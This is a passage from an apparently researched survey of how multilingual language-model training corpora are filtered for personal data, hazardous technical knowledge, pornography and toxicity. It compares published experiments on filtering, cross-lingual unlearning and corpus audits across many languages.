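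They also measured how much a model's perplexity on a text fell after training. It fell more in the four smaller languages, which Satvaty and colleagues interpret as a greater risk that an outsider could work out whether a given text was in the training data. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a model that starts with little Slovenian learns the language in general, so its perplexity would also fall on Slovenian texts it had never seen.

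Leakage may depend on more than the amount of text. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) trained models on medical text in English, Spanish, French and Italian and found the most leakage in Italian. They link the differences to the languages' structure, such as how redundant each language is.

No study discussed here measured whether models memorise phone numbers, addresses or identity numbers more often in low-resource languages, so the higher risk remains plausible but unproven.

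Besides masking personal data, Apertus's developers tried to limit memorisation during training. They used Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model isn't trained to predict them at those points in the text. Whether a token is left out depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are left out of every exact copy of a passage. *Apertus* reports that this strongly suppressed verbatim recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

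The method probably protects long passages much better than short strings. If each token has a 2% chance of being left out, a 200-token passage has a 98% chance of at least one gap, but a ten-token phone number has only an 18% chance. A phone number that follows different sentences on different pages would also have different gaps each time, so the model could learn all of it. To test recall, the developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data between one and 128 times. Someone could run the same test with invented Swahili and English contact details, inserted equally often, and compare how many the model repeats in each language.

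## Filters for hazardous technical knowledge

The newest filters target hazardous technical text that blocklists, toxicity classifiers and masking miss, mainly text on biological and chemical weapons. The filters whose language is reported were all built for English, so a model might still learn the hazardous information from pages in other languages.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM, an English-language web corpus.

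The filter starts with a word list. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, to search about 15,000 research papers on the unwanted topics for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. Any document with at least two of these terms is suspect. The strong version of the filter deletes every suspect document. In weaker versions, a small classifier trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents selects which ones to delete.

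The strong filter, which used only a word list, removed 8.42% of the web documents. Much of this text must have been harmless, because the list includes terms as general as "bioinformatics". When the classifier made the final decision, deleting only documents it scored above 0.5, the share fell to 0.94%. The word list alone therefore removed about nine documents for every one that the classifier rated as likely hazardous.

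O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a four-option multiple-choice test. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a component of it, so that the test itself doesn't spread dangerous information. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help with one.

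O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, no better than guessing. Their averages on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning were nearly the same, at 56.1% and 55.5%.

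The effect also largely survived 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers, more than ten times as many steps as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information in a document a user gives it.

### Anthropic's experiment and two with harmless stand-ins

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried six kinds of detector and had a language model write test documents to score all of them except a simple search for listed names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which had an F1 of 0.94.

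They then trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above 25%. Even the unfiltered model scored low, so the experiment is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* of how much a filter can remove. Chen and colleagues don't state which languages the training text contained or what share of it they removed.

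Chen and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to double-check the documents that the small model had flagged. With this extra step, filtering slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they tested on. Jansen and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained classifiers on tweets and applied them to web pages.

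Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models on the educational part of FineWeb, which is English, and filtered out individual tokens, so a page could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. The effect grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Deleting whole documents instead only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing power.

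All these filters miss some text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Beyond Data Filtering* by training a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, unfiltered pages in other languages could make an English filter much less effective. But the comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because any Spanish story teaches some Spanish, while a particular technical fact may appear in only a handful of documents.

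Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about classifier errors. They found that even a poor classifier can filter well if its cut-off is low enough, though it also removes some harmless text. This helps only if the classifier works at all in the language being filtered.

Shilov and colleagues propose confining unwanted knowledge to one part of the network during training, then deleting that part. In their tests, unwanted text that nobody had labelled mostly changed the same part of the network as labelled text. This could be useful for languages without a filter, but the researchers tested it only on the Spanish stories and on biology articles in English Wikipedia. They didn't test whether unlabelled Russian biology text would change the same part of the network as labelled English biology text.

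### Where the technical text is

None of these studies counted hazardous documents by language. A rough comparison can assume that every language in FineWeb2 contains likely hazardous documents at the rate O'Brien and colleagues' classifier found in English, 0.94%. Russian, with 605 million documents, would then have about 5.7 million. The 1,665 language-script pairs with fewer than 10,000 documents each would have at most 33,000 in total, or about 20 each on average.

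Both numbers are probably too high, because DCLM's builders selected pages for quality, which tends to favour scientific writing. The estimate for small languages is likely to be further off, since their corpora consist mostly of religious text and Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia describes diseases and poisons, but rarely in as much detail as a research paper. The worry therefore applies mainly to Russian, Chinese and other languages used in universities and scientific journals, and much less to Quechua.

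Extending a hazardous-knowledge filter to those languages looks easier than extending a toxicity filter. Technical terms usually have standard translations, and many gene and chemical names stay in Latin letters, so even the untranslated English list might catch some Russian papers. Russian researchers could also supply examples to train a classifier. Russian and Turkish noun endings would still cause a term list to miss some matches, as they do with lists of insults.

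The strong filter could remove valuable text in smaller languages. A Hausa page about a disease outbreak might well contain two terms from a translated list, and Hausa has far fewer health pages to lose than English. O'Brien and colleagues were able to make up for deleted documents by repeating a little of the remaining text, but repeating other text wouldn't replace the only good page on a vaccine.

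Outsiders can't check whether commercial developers have extended their filters in this way. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how, or how much.

Anyone can download and modify the Apertus models. *Apertus* acknowledges that refusals alone can't protect such models, and that their safety has to come from what they never learned. In spot tests, the models gave no military tactics detailed enough to be useful. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports the same for military and other dual-use knowledge, even in versions modified to stop refusing. This is mildly reassuring, but the account of the later test doesn't name the languages used, and a model can fail to give useful detail because it is not very capable.

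### Whether facts cross from one language to another

The most direct test would be to train a multilingual model with hazardous text removed only from its English data, then question it in every language. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. Studies of harmless facts provide indirect evidence.

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and Malkin, 2025) asked eight models questions in 12 languages about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of those languages. Even the best models struggled to answer in the other languages, including when they could answer in the article's language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through its training. Whether the model could recall a fact depended mostly on how often the fact appeared in the training text, whatever the language, but it could also recall some rare facts in other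 languages because it had learned them in English.

A weakness of such studies is that a tested fact may also appear in the training data in another language without the researchers knowing. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) addresses this by further training an English model on Persian text altered so that the model couldn't learn the tested facts from it. Only a small fraction of what the model knew in English carried over to Persian. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) adds 2,048 invented facts (for example, that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles) to the pretraining data in one language and tests the model in another. The facts don't carry over well.

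*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five languages. The researchers used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and taught the model Qwen2.5-7B the answers in one language after pretraining. The table gives scores out of 100 for how well the model's answers about a small sample of these invented authors matched the facts.

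| Taught in | Asked in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Chinese | 8 | 82 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| German | 16 | 12 | 90 | 16 | 7 |
| Russian | 12 | 13 | 5 | 95 | 7 |
| Turkish | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 99 |

These scores understate how much the model had learned. When Xiang and colleagues taught the facts in English, asked in German and told the model to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. When they taught the facts in Russian and asked in English, having the model reply in Russian added 20 points. The model often seems to have retrieved the fact but failed to express it in the language of the question.

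Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, came closest to testing a corpus with an English-only filter. They further trained Llama 3 8B on true news articles in English mixed with false ones in a single language, and repeated this for nine languages, including Hausa, Urdu and Javanese. They then asked, in each language, 100 questions about the false stories. Questions in the language of the false articles produced at least 60 false answers. Lu and Koehn write that English questions produced at least 20 whatever the language of the false articles, but this doesn't fit their Hausa result, with 82 false answers in Hausa and no more than 11 in any other language.

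Models can therefore recall facts in a language other than the one they learned them in, but much less reliably. This offers limited protection against unfiltered Russian text, because the model could still answer well in Russian. But it suggests that hazardous text in a very small language would add little to the model's answers in English. Conversely, a model that answers a technical question in Hausa has probably learned the facts mostly from larger languages, so filtering text in those languages would do more for safety in Hausa than filtering Hausa text.

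Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and several taught the facts after pretraining. Larger models might share facts between languages more readily.

### Unlearning in one language and testing in others

Unlearning means training a finished model to stop giving certain facts. Unlike filtering, it happens after the model has learned the facts, and the model may keep them in some form. Still, experiments on unlearning show whether removing a fact in one language also removes it in others.

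Making a model unlearn a fact in one language often doesn't remove it in others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught a model the TOFU facts in ten languages, then made it unlearn some of them in one. The effect stayed mostly in that language, with some carry-over between related or well-resourced languages such as English and French. This is what one would expect if a hazardous text existed in ten languages and someone removed only one copy.

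Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in one language and had it unlearn them in another. After unlearning in English, the model's score on facts taught and tested in the same language fell by 55 points for Turkish, 41 for German and 10 for Russian, but did not fall for Chinese. Shared script and the amount of pretraining text in each language both seem to matter. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses facts without erasing them.

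Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found that most unlearning methods failed outside the language they were applied in, and that only their own method worked across languages. Newer models did better than their predecessors. Unlearning in several languages always improved the result in a language they had left out. If the same held for filtering, a corpus builder could protect many languages by filtering a few large ones.

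Only one of these studies used a subject close to hazardous knowledge. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, made Llama 3.1 unlearn school chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, then tested it in those languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian. The result depended on which layers they changed. Changing a layer near the output had almost no effect, while changing one near the input cut chemistry scores to 2% or less in all seven languages but also cut scores on history and law from 58% to 1% in German. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers rather than just forgotten chemistry. Li and colleagues report that changing a middle layer removed the chemistry almost completely and preserved the model's other knowledge.

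A test of unlearning that recognises only answers in the language of the question could also miss facts that the model still gives. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes models that, after unlearning in English, answer in a different language from the question.

Lu and Koehn's results suggest that the language of the original text matters most. When the false stories had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers across all the question languages. When the stories had been in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those to questions in the original language. Answers to questions in low-resource languages improved less, and in some cases, especially in Armenian, the model gave more false answers than before. Unlearning in both English and the original language removed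 nearly all the false answers.

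## What audits found in the text that got through

In most low-resource languages, a site blocklist and a few masking patterns are the only harm filters applied to web text before a model trains on it. To find out how much harmful text gets past them, several groups have read samples, searched for offensive words or counted repeated phrases. They mostly counted pornography, which is easier to recognise than abuse, especially for someone who can't read the language.

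### One hundred lines per language

Kreutzer and colleagues organised the broadest of these audits, in which 51 volunteers examined 205 single-language corpora from five datasets. OSCAR and mC4 hold ordinary text for training language models. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix hold sentences paired with translations, mainly for training translation systems.

The volunteers took about 100 random lines from each corpus, ranging from single words to short paragraphs. One volunteer judged each line, mainly on whether it was in the right language and, in the paired datasets, whether the translation was correct. The volunteers also flagged offensive and pornographic lines. They covered the smallest languages in each dataset and others for which proficient speakers were available, so the languages were not chosen at random.

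CCAligned had the worst results. Kreutzer and colleagues write that more than 10% of the lines were pornographic in 11 of its languages, but their detailed results show only nine such languages. In the table, a line counts as being in the right languages if both halves of the pair are, even if the translation is wrong.

| Language in CCAligned | Pornographic lines | Lines in the right languages |
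|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 24% | 33% |
| Wolof | 18% | 2% |
| Latvian | 14% | 90% |
| Nepali | 14% | 62% |
| Swati | 14% | 26% |
| Afrikaans | 12% | 94% |
| Mongolian | 12% | 75% |
| Central Kurdish | 11% | 34% |
| Tswana | 10% | 7% |

Under 2% of the lines paired real Wolof with English, so hardly any of the pornography labelled Wolof can have been usable Wolof. A better language identifier would have helped, but a toxicity classifier for Wolof would not have helped much. In Afrikaans, by contrast, at least half of the flagged lines must have been in the right languages.

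Such mislabelling is common in small languages. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of corpora in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, cites an earlier check of samples from CCAligned, OSCAR and WikiMatrix in which only 12.8% of the Lombard data was correct.

The amount of text in a language doesn't explain the CCAligned results. Latvian has 4.9 million sentence pairs and Oromo 22,000, while the volunteers flagged 1% of the lines in Hausa and none in Igbo, Yoruba or Amharic. How CCAligned was built probably matters more. It matches pages whose web addresses differ only in a language code, such as "en" and "lv". A pornography site that machine-translates every page into dozens of languages fits this pattern.

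In the other datasets, the same languages often have a much smaller share of lines flagged as pornographic, as the next table shows. A dash means the volunteers did not examine the language in that dataset.

| Language | CCAligned | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 14% | – | 0% |
| Afrikaans | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Mongolian | 12% | 0% | – |
| Javanese | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Hausa | 1% | – | 2% |
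| Amharic | 0% | 0% | – |
| Yoruba | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spanish | 5% | 3% | – |
| Dutch | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Developers train language models mainly on text like that in OSCAR and mC4, although some add translated pairs. The 24% figure for Oromo comes from translated pairs, so it is a poor guide to the Oromo text in a typical model's training data. The volunteers did not examine Oromo in OSCAR or mC4.

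### How far 100 lines can be trusted

A sample of 100 lines gives only a rough estimate. If 24 of them are pornographic, the true share in the corpus is probably between 17% and 33% (a 95% confidence interval). The published percentages imply that the volunteers read more than 900 lines of Wolof, so that estimate is more precise, with an interval of about 16% to 21%.

An audit can find no pornography in a sample of 100 lines even if the corpus contains some. If 3% of the corpus were pornographic, the chance of drawing 100 clean lines would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A clean sample therefore rules out shares well above 3%, but not 1% or 2%. In a corpus of a million lines, a 2% share would be 20,000 pornographic lines.

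The volunteers also made errors. Many couldn't read the languages they judged and relied on dictionaries and web searches. When Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work, the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a CCAligned line was correct. The researchers didn't report agreement on pornography, which a non-speaker might recognise from the line's source website but could also miss.

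### Whether mC4's word list helped

mC4's builders deleted pages that contained a listed word, but only in the languages for which they had a list. The OSCAR release in this audit had no filter for harmful text at all. Comparing the two should therefore show what the word lists achieved.

Kreutzer and colleagues averaged their results in two ways. One average gives every language the same weight, so Yoruba counts as much as English. The other weights each language by its number of sentences, which comes closer to the share of pornography in the dataset as a whole.

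| Dataset | Pornographic lines, languages weighted equally | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 5.30% | 2.86% |
| OSCAR | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| mC4 | 0.36% | 0.08% |

mC4 has only slightly less pornography than OSCAR when each language counts equally, but about a twentieth as much when languages are weighted by size. One would expect this if the word lists worked well in English and other large languages but did little elsewhere.

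However, the averages are too unreliable to establish this. English makes up about 70% of the weight in OSCAR's second average, so the one pornographic line in the English sample accounts for 0.7 of the 1.63 percentage points. The volunteers flagged no English lines in mC4, but a single one would have raised its average from 0.08% to about 0.6%. The published equal-weight averages are also higher than a plain mean of the detailed results, which is 0.33% for OSCAR and 3.7% for CCAligned, and the audit doesn't explain why.

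A better test is to compare languages that the volunteers examined in both datasets. In English, French, Italian, Dutch and Chinese, which all have a Shutterstock word list, they flagged 13 of about 500 lines in OSCAR and none of about 500 in mC4. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The word lists may not be the only reason the volunteers found less pornography in mC4 than in OSCAR. mC4 also drops pages with fewer than three long lines of text, which probably removes many pornographic video sites whose pages consist of short captions. The volunteers also split mC4, but not OSCAR, into sentences. In all five languages, the average OSCAR line was more than twice as long as the average mC4 sentence, so it was more likely to contain something pornographic.

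Another possible explanation for the pattern is that OSCAR's smaller corpora contained very little pornography even with no filter, so a word list would have had almost nothing to remove. The volunteers read roughly 100 lines or more in each of 26 OSCAR languages. They flagged 16 of about 600 lines in the six largest, but only one line, in Telugu, across the other 20. The 19 languages with no flagged lines include Swahili, Amharic, Quechua and Uzbek, and their samples total about 2,000 lines.

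The mC4 results only partly fit this. The volunteers flagged 1% or 2% of the lines in Hausa, Sundanese, Javanese, Hawaiian and Igbo, none of which has a Shutterstock list. But they also flagged 1% to 3% in Hindi, Swedish, Japanese and Portuguese, which do have one. Each of these percentages represents one to five flagged lines. The word lists probably helped in large languages, but there is no good evidence on whether their absence did harm in small ones.

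### The HPLT inspection

Newer corpora usually filter adult sites in every language, and later audits found less pornography in them. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) describe one such corpus in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. It covers 193 language varieties and draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, another large collection of saved web pages. They removed short pages, pages with low quality scores and pages on the UT1 adult list, then asked native or fluent speakers to check what was left in 22 languages.

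Each language had a sample of 200 documents, except for Russian, which had 600. The speakers saw up to 1,000 characters of each document and judged whether it was in the right language, whether it looked unnatural and whether it looked pornographic. They found no pornography in 11 of the languages, including Arabic, Marathi and Scottish Gaelic. In 10 others, including Bengali, Hindi, English and Russian, they marked 1% or 2% of the documents as pornographic.

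Turkish was the exception, at 6% (12 of 200 documents). The confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%, so sampling chance probably doesn't fully explain the result. Turkish has a great deal of text online, and Burchell and colleagues don't say why it did so much worse. A gap in UT1's coverage of Turkish sites is one possible explanation.

The inspection is reassuring about the languages it covered, but most of them are European and none are from sub-Saharan Africa. The sources of the text give some indirect evidence about the languages it left out. In Dyula, Fon and Bemba, at least 95% of HPLT's documents come from religious websites, which presumably contain very little pornography. Other African languages have more varied sources, with news sites supplying 48% of the documents in Tigrinya and 38% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

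Burchell and colleagues also note that no pornographic site is among the most common sources for any language, and take this as a sign that the filter worked. It shows that the filter caught the biggest sites, but hundreds of small, unlisted ones could still be present without any of them being a top source.

FineWeb-C covers many more languages, but its "problematic" label doesn't measure harm. Volunteers who rate FineWeb2 pages for educational value can apply the label to offensive pages, garbled text, and pages in the wrong language. In HPLT's Asturian sample, about 31% of documents were in the wrong language, mostly Spanish or related languages, and none were pornographic. A single "problematic" label would have made Asturian look like the most harmful of the 22 languages.

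### Adult spam in the Slovak part of FineWeb2

An audit can also search a whole corpus for a known kind of page. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* gave an AI agent search tools to find defects in the 26.5 million documents of FineWeb2's Slovak part. For each defect, the agent wrote a rule that selects the affected documents. A native speaker then judged samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

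The agent found three overlapping groups of adult spam, mostly pages stuffed with search terms. The broadest group contains every document with at least three matches on a list of profanities, a total of 102,474 documents, or 0.39% of the corpus. The speaker judged 19 of them and called 16 defective, meaning they were junk or weren't in Slovak.

All of these pages had passed FineWeb2's adult-site blocklist. They also looked like good Slovak to the software, with language scores often above 0.99.

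Burchell and colleagues found no pornography in their sample of 200 Slovak documents from HPLT. The FineWeb2 audit found 100,000 documents of adult spam, or 0.39%. If HPLT had the same share, a sample of 200 documents would contain none 46% of the time, so the two audits are compatible.

The rule finds only pages with several listed words, so the 0.39% is not a full count. One of the simpler methods the researchers tried for comparison found a separate group of 1,717 adult pages. They measured how many of the selected documents were defective but not how many defective documents the rules missed.

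The share of adult spam in the Slovak documents also changed over time, from a peak of 2.3% in one 2020 crawl to 0.06% across the eight newest crawls. Someone who audited only recent crawls would conclude that the problem had nearly disappeared, but a training set built from all the crawls would still include the older pages.

The rules run over the whole corpus in under a second because they use a profanity count already computed for each document. That count comes from a redistributed version of the Slovak data and isn't in FineWeb2's original release. To repeat the search in another language, an auditor would first have to find a decent word list and count its matches in each document.

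### Searching for slurs in four languages

Counts from a word search over a whole corpus can also be mistaken for the prevalence of harmful text. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2, as filtered for a Swiss language model, and searched them for entries from Weaponized Words, a lexicon of slurs and other insults. Exact-phrase searches found an average of 7,590 documents per entry in German, 7,607 in French, 5,887 in Italian and 21 in Swiss German.

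The first three figures are probably too low. By default, the search software, Elasticsearch, stops counting at 10,000 matches, and the averages are so close to that limit that many searches probably reached it. We therefore can't tell from them whether the German text contains more abuse than the Italian. The Swiss German figure is well below the limit, but that corpus is only 113 megabytes, compared with 634 gigabytes for German. The researchers ran 53 searches in each corpus, so they presumably used the same list for both, and a list of standard German insults would miss many dialect spellings.

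Many of the matches are also harmless. The top results for *halt die Fresse* ("shut your trap") include a humour website, a page of translations and a mug in a band's online shop. A looser search in the same study returns any document that contains at least one word of the phrase, which in German includes every page with *die*, a form of "the".

Altemir Marinas and colleagues present these searches as a demonstration of the index, which is better suited to finding examples than to measuring harm. An auditor could use it to collect every page containing a particular slur, then have a speaker of the language read a random sample. Most searches take well under a second, which is fast enough for this.

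### Pornography and gambling in Chinese corpora

Some Chinese corpora are in a worse state than anything described so far, even though Chinese has an enormous web, plenty of labelled data and many researchers. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 open corpora and six yearly snapshots of Common Crawl after spam phrases turned up in ChatGPT's vocabulary.

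The researchers looked for repeated phrases by training a tokenizer on a sample of each corpus. A tokenizer builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging characters that often occur side by side, so a stock phrase such as "watch online" becomes a single token. They looked up each token with at least three Chinese characters in a search engine, and a language model used the results to sort the tokens into normal text, adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and anomalous phrases. Its labels matched the experts' labels for 97% of the tokens in a test set.

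The table gives the share of these longer tokens that belong to the two most relevant categories, counting every occurrence.

| Chinese text from | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, February 2026 | 68.72% | 0.21% |
| OSCAR 23.01 | 76.10% | 0.56% |
| mC4 | 0.31% | 23.17% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1.95% | 1.61% |
| CulturaX | 0.15% | 2.45% |
| SkyPile | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| WuDao | 0.10% | 0.01% |

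These percentages are shares of longer tokens, not of documents. The count leaves out most ordinary Chinese words, which have only one or two characters, but includes the long phrases that spam pages repeat. Gambling accounts for 23% of the longer tokens in mC4, yet Kreutzer and colleagues rated 92% of their Chinese mC4 lines as correct text. They also flagged only 1 of 100 Chinese lines in OSCAR, though in a release several years older than OSCAR 23.01. The share of pornographic pages in OSCAR 23.01 is probably far below 76%.

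Comparisons between the corpora are more informative, because Zhang and colleagues measured them all the same way. OSCAR labels pages from adult sites but keeps them, so its figure reflects the training data a developer gets by ignoring the labels. mC4 has little adult content but a lot of gambling content. This fits its word list, which is mostly sexual and obscene terms and would let a page of betting advertisements through. CulturaX combines mC4 with OSCAR, then filters sites and cleans the text, and has far less adult and gambling content.

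SkyPile and WuDao, built specifically for Chinese, are among the cleanest corpora. The two worst are multilingual corpora whose builders applied a general recipe to Chinese. Plentiful data and tools for a language evidently don't keep a corpus clean unless its builders use them.

The share of adult content in the raw crawls also varies from year to year. It made up 25% of the longer tokens in the February 2021 crawl, 56% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. Some of this variation could be chance, since Zhang and colleagues used one crawl per year.

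The vocabulary of spam changes too, which makes word lists less effective. The researchers found 106,671 tokens outside the normal category across the 11 corpora, and 96% of them appeared in only one corpus. Some harmful phrases consist entirely of innocent words, such as the name of a gambling brand that combines the Chinese for "Philippines" with a term that can mean "apply for a PhD".

Zhang and colleagues warn that their percentages don't apply to other languages. When they tried the method on English, it found only 413 suspicious tokens, compared with 76,404 in Chinese, because English spam phrases span several words, which the tokenizer doesn't merge into one token. The method would probably have the same problem with Hausa or Swahili. It might work better in Thai or Burmese, which don't put spaces between words, but it would still need a language model that can interpret the search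 results.

### Abuse, personal data and hazardous text

The audits contain much less evidence about other kinds of harm. Kreutzer and colleagues report that, with languages weighted equally, 0.14% of lines in OSCAR, 0.06% in mC4 and 0.01% in CCAligned were offensive. The method may partly explain why these figures are so low. A volunteer with a dictionary can often tell that a line advertises pornography, but is much less likely to notice an insult that depends on slang or local politics. A hateful remark may also look harmless as a single line without the rest of the page.

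HPLT's inspectors weren't asked to check for abuse. The corpus probably contains less of it than the web does, because its builders set the text extractor to leave out comment sections. A corpus with many forum pages could contain far more abuse than pornography, and none of the audits described here would have detected this in a small language.

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* found that FineWeb2's masking of personal data missed few email addresses in Slovak text. About 3.74% of the documents sampled contain a placeholder left by the masking, while only 0.009% contain an email address it missed. The researchers did not count names, phone numbers or identity numbers, which FineWeb2 doesn't mask. None of these audits looked for hazardous technical knowledge.

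Better estimates wouldn't require much work in any one language. If about 0.4% of a corpus is harmful, an auditor would need a random sample of roughly 3,800 lines to estimate the share to within 0.2 percentage points. Kreutzer and colleagues report that a native speaker got through 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes. At that speed, 3,800 would take about an hour and a quarter. Judging abuse takes more thought than checking grammar, and whole pages take longer than sentences, but a Hausa speaker could probably finish within a few days. Someone unfamiliar with the language needed up to two hours for 100 lines, so the same sample could take them 76 hours, and they would still miss most of the insults.

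## What unfiltered text does to a model

Audits can show that a corpus contains harmful text, but not that the text changes how a model behaves. To test for that effect, researchers need to compare models that differ only in how much harmful text they trained on. They have run such experiments almost entirely in English.

Comparing existing models across languages is easier, but the results are hard to interpret. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites a test in 17 languages in which models tended to continue web text more toxically in languages with fewer resources. Weak filtering could explain this, but models also get less safety training in those languages, and the test prompts may be more provocative and the scoring software less accurate.

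### Removing toxic pages from English training data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 English models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one aspect of the training data at a time. To study toxicity, they took a version of C4 made without its bad-word filter, scored the pages with Perspective API and removed those above a cut-off. The mildest filter removed 2% of the text and the strictest 39%.

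Stricter filters made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it, even after further training on labelled examples. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained with the opposite filter, which removed the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores.

Toxicity filtering also hurt performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Having less text to learn from may explain some of the drop, as Longpre and colleagues note, but not all of it, because a quality filter that removed 54% of the text raised the average by 0.7%. The pages that Perspective API rated as highly toxic were also about 2.5 times as long as the average page and tended to be better written, so the toxicity filter probably removed a lot of useful prose.

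The quality filters also made the models more likely to write toxic text. Apertus's developers applied a quality filter but no toxicity filter in 12 languages. Their quality filter works differently and may not have the same effect, but it does not necessarily remove the need for a toxicity filter.

The researchers also trained models on the Pile, a mixed English corpus, with one source removed at a time. Removing books lowered the models' toxic-generation score by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. Wikipedia's large share of many small-language corpora may therefore keep the toxicity of a model's writing in those languages fairly low.

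### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so its behavior after safety training matters more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text in the pretraining data makes a model easier to correct. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and the total training data from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

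They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful answers. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Another method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes, pushing that activity away from a direction associated with toxicity.

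The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the correction damaged the model's general ability.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
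| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model without correction but less toxic after every kind of correction, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity but did much more damage to the 4chan model's general ability. The results for weak steering are more convincing, because the two models' losses were almost the same.

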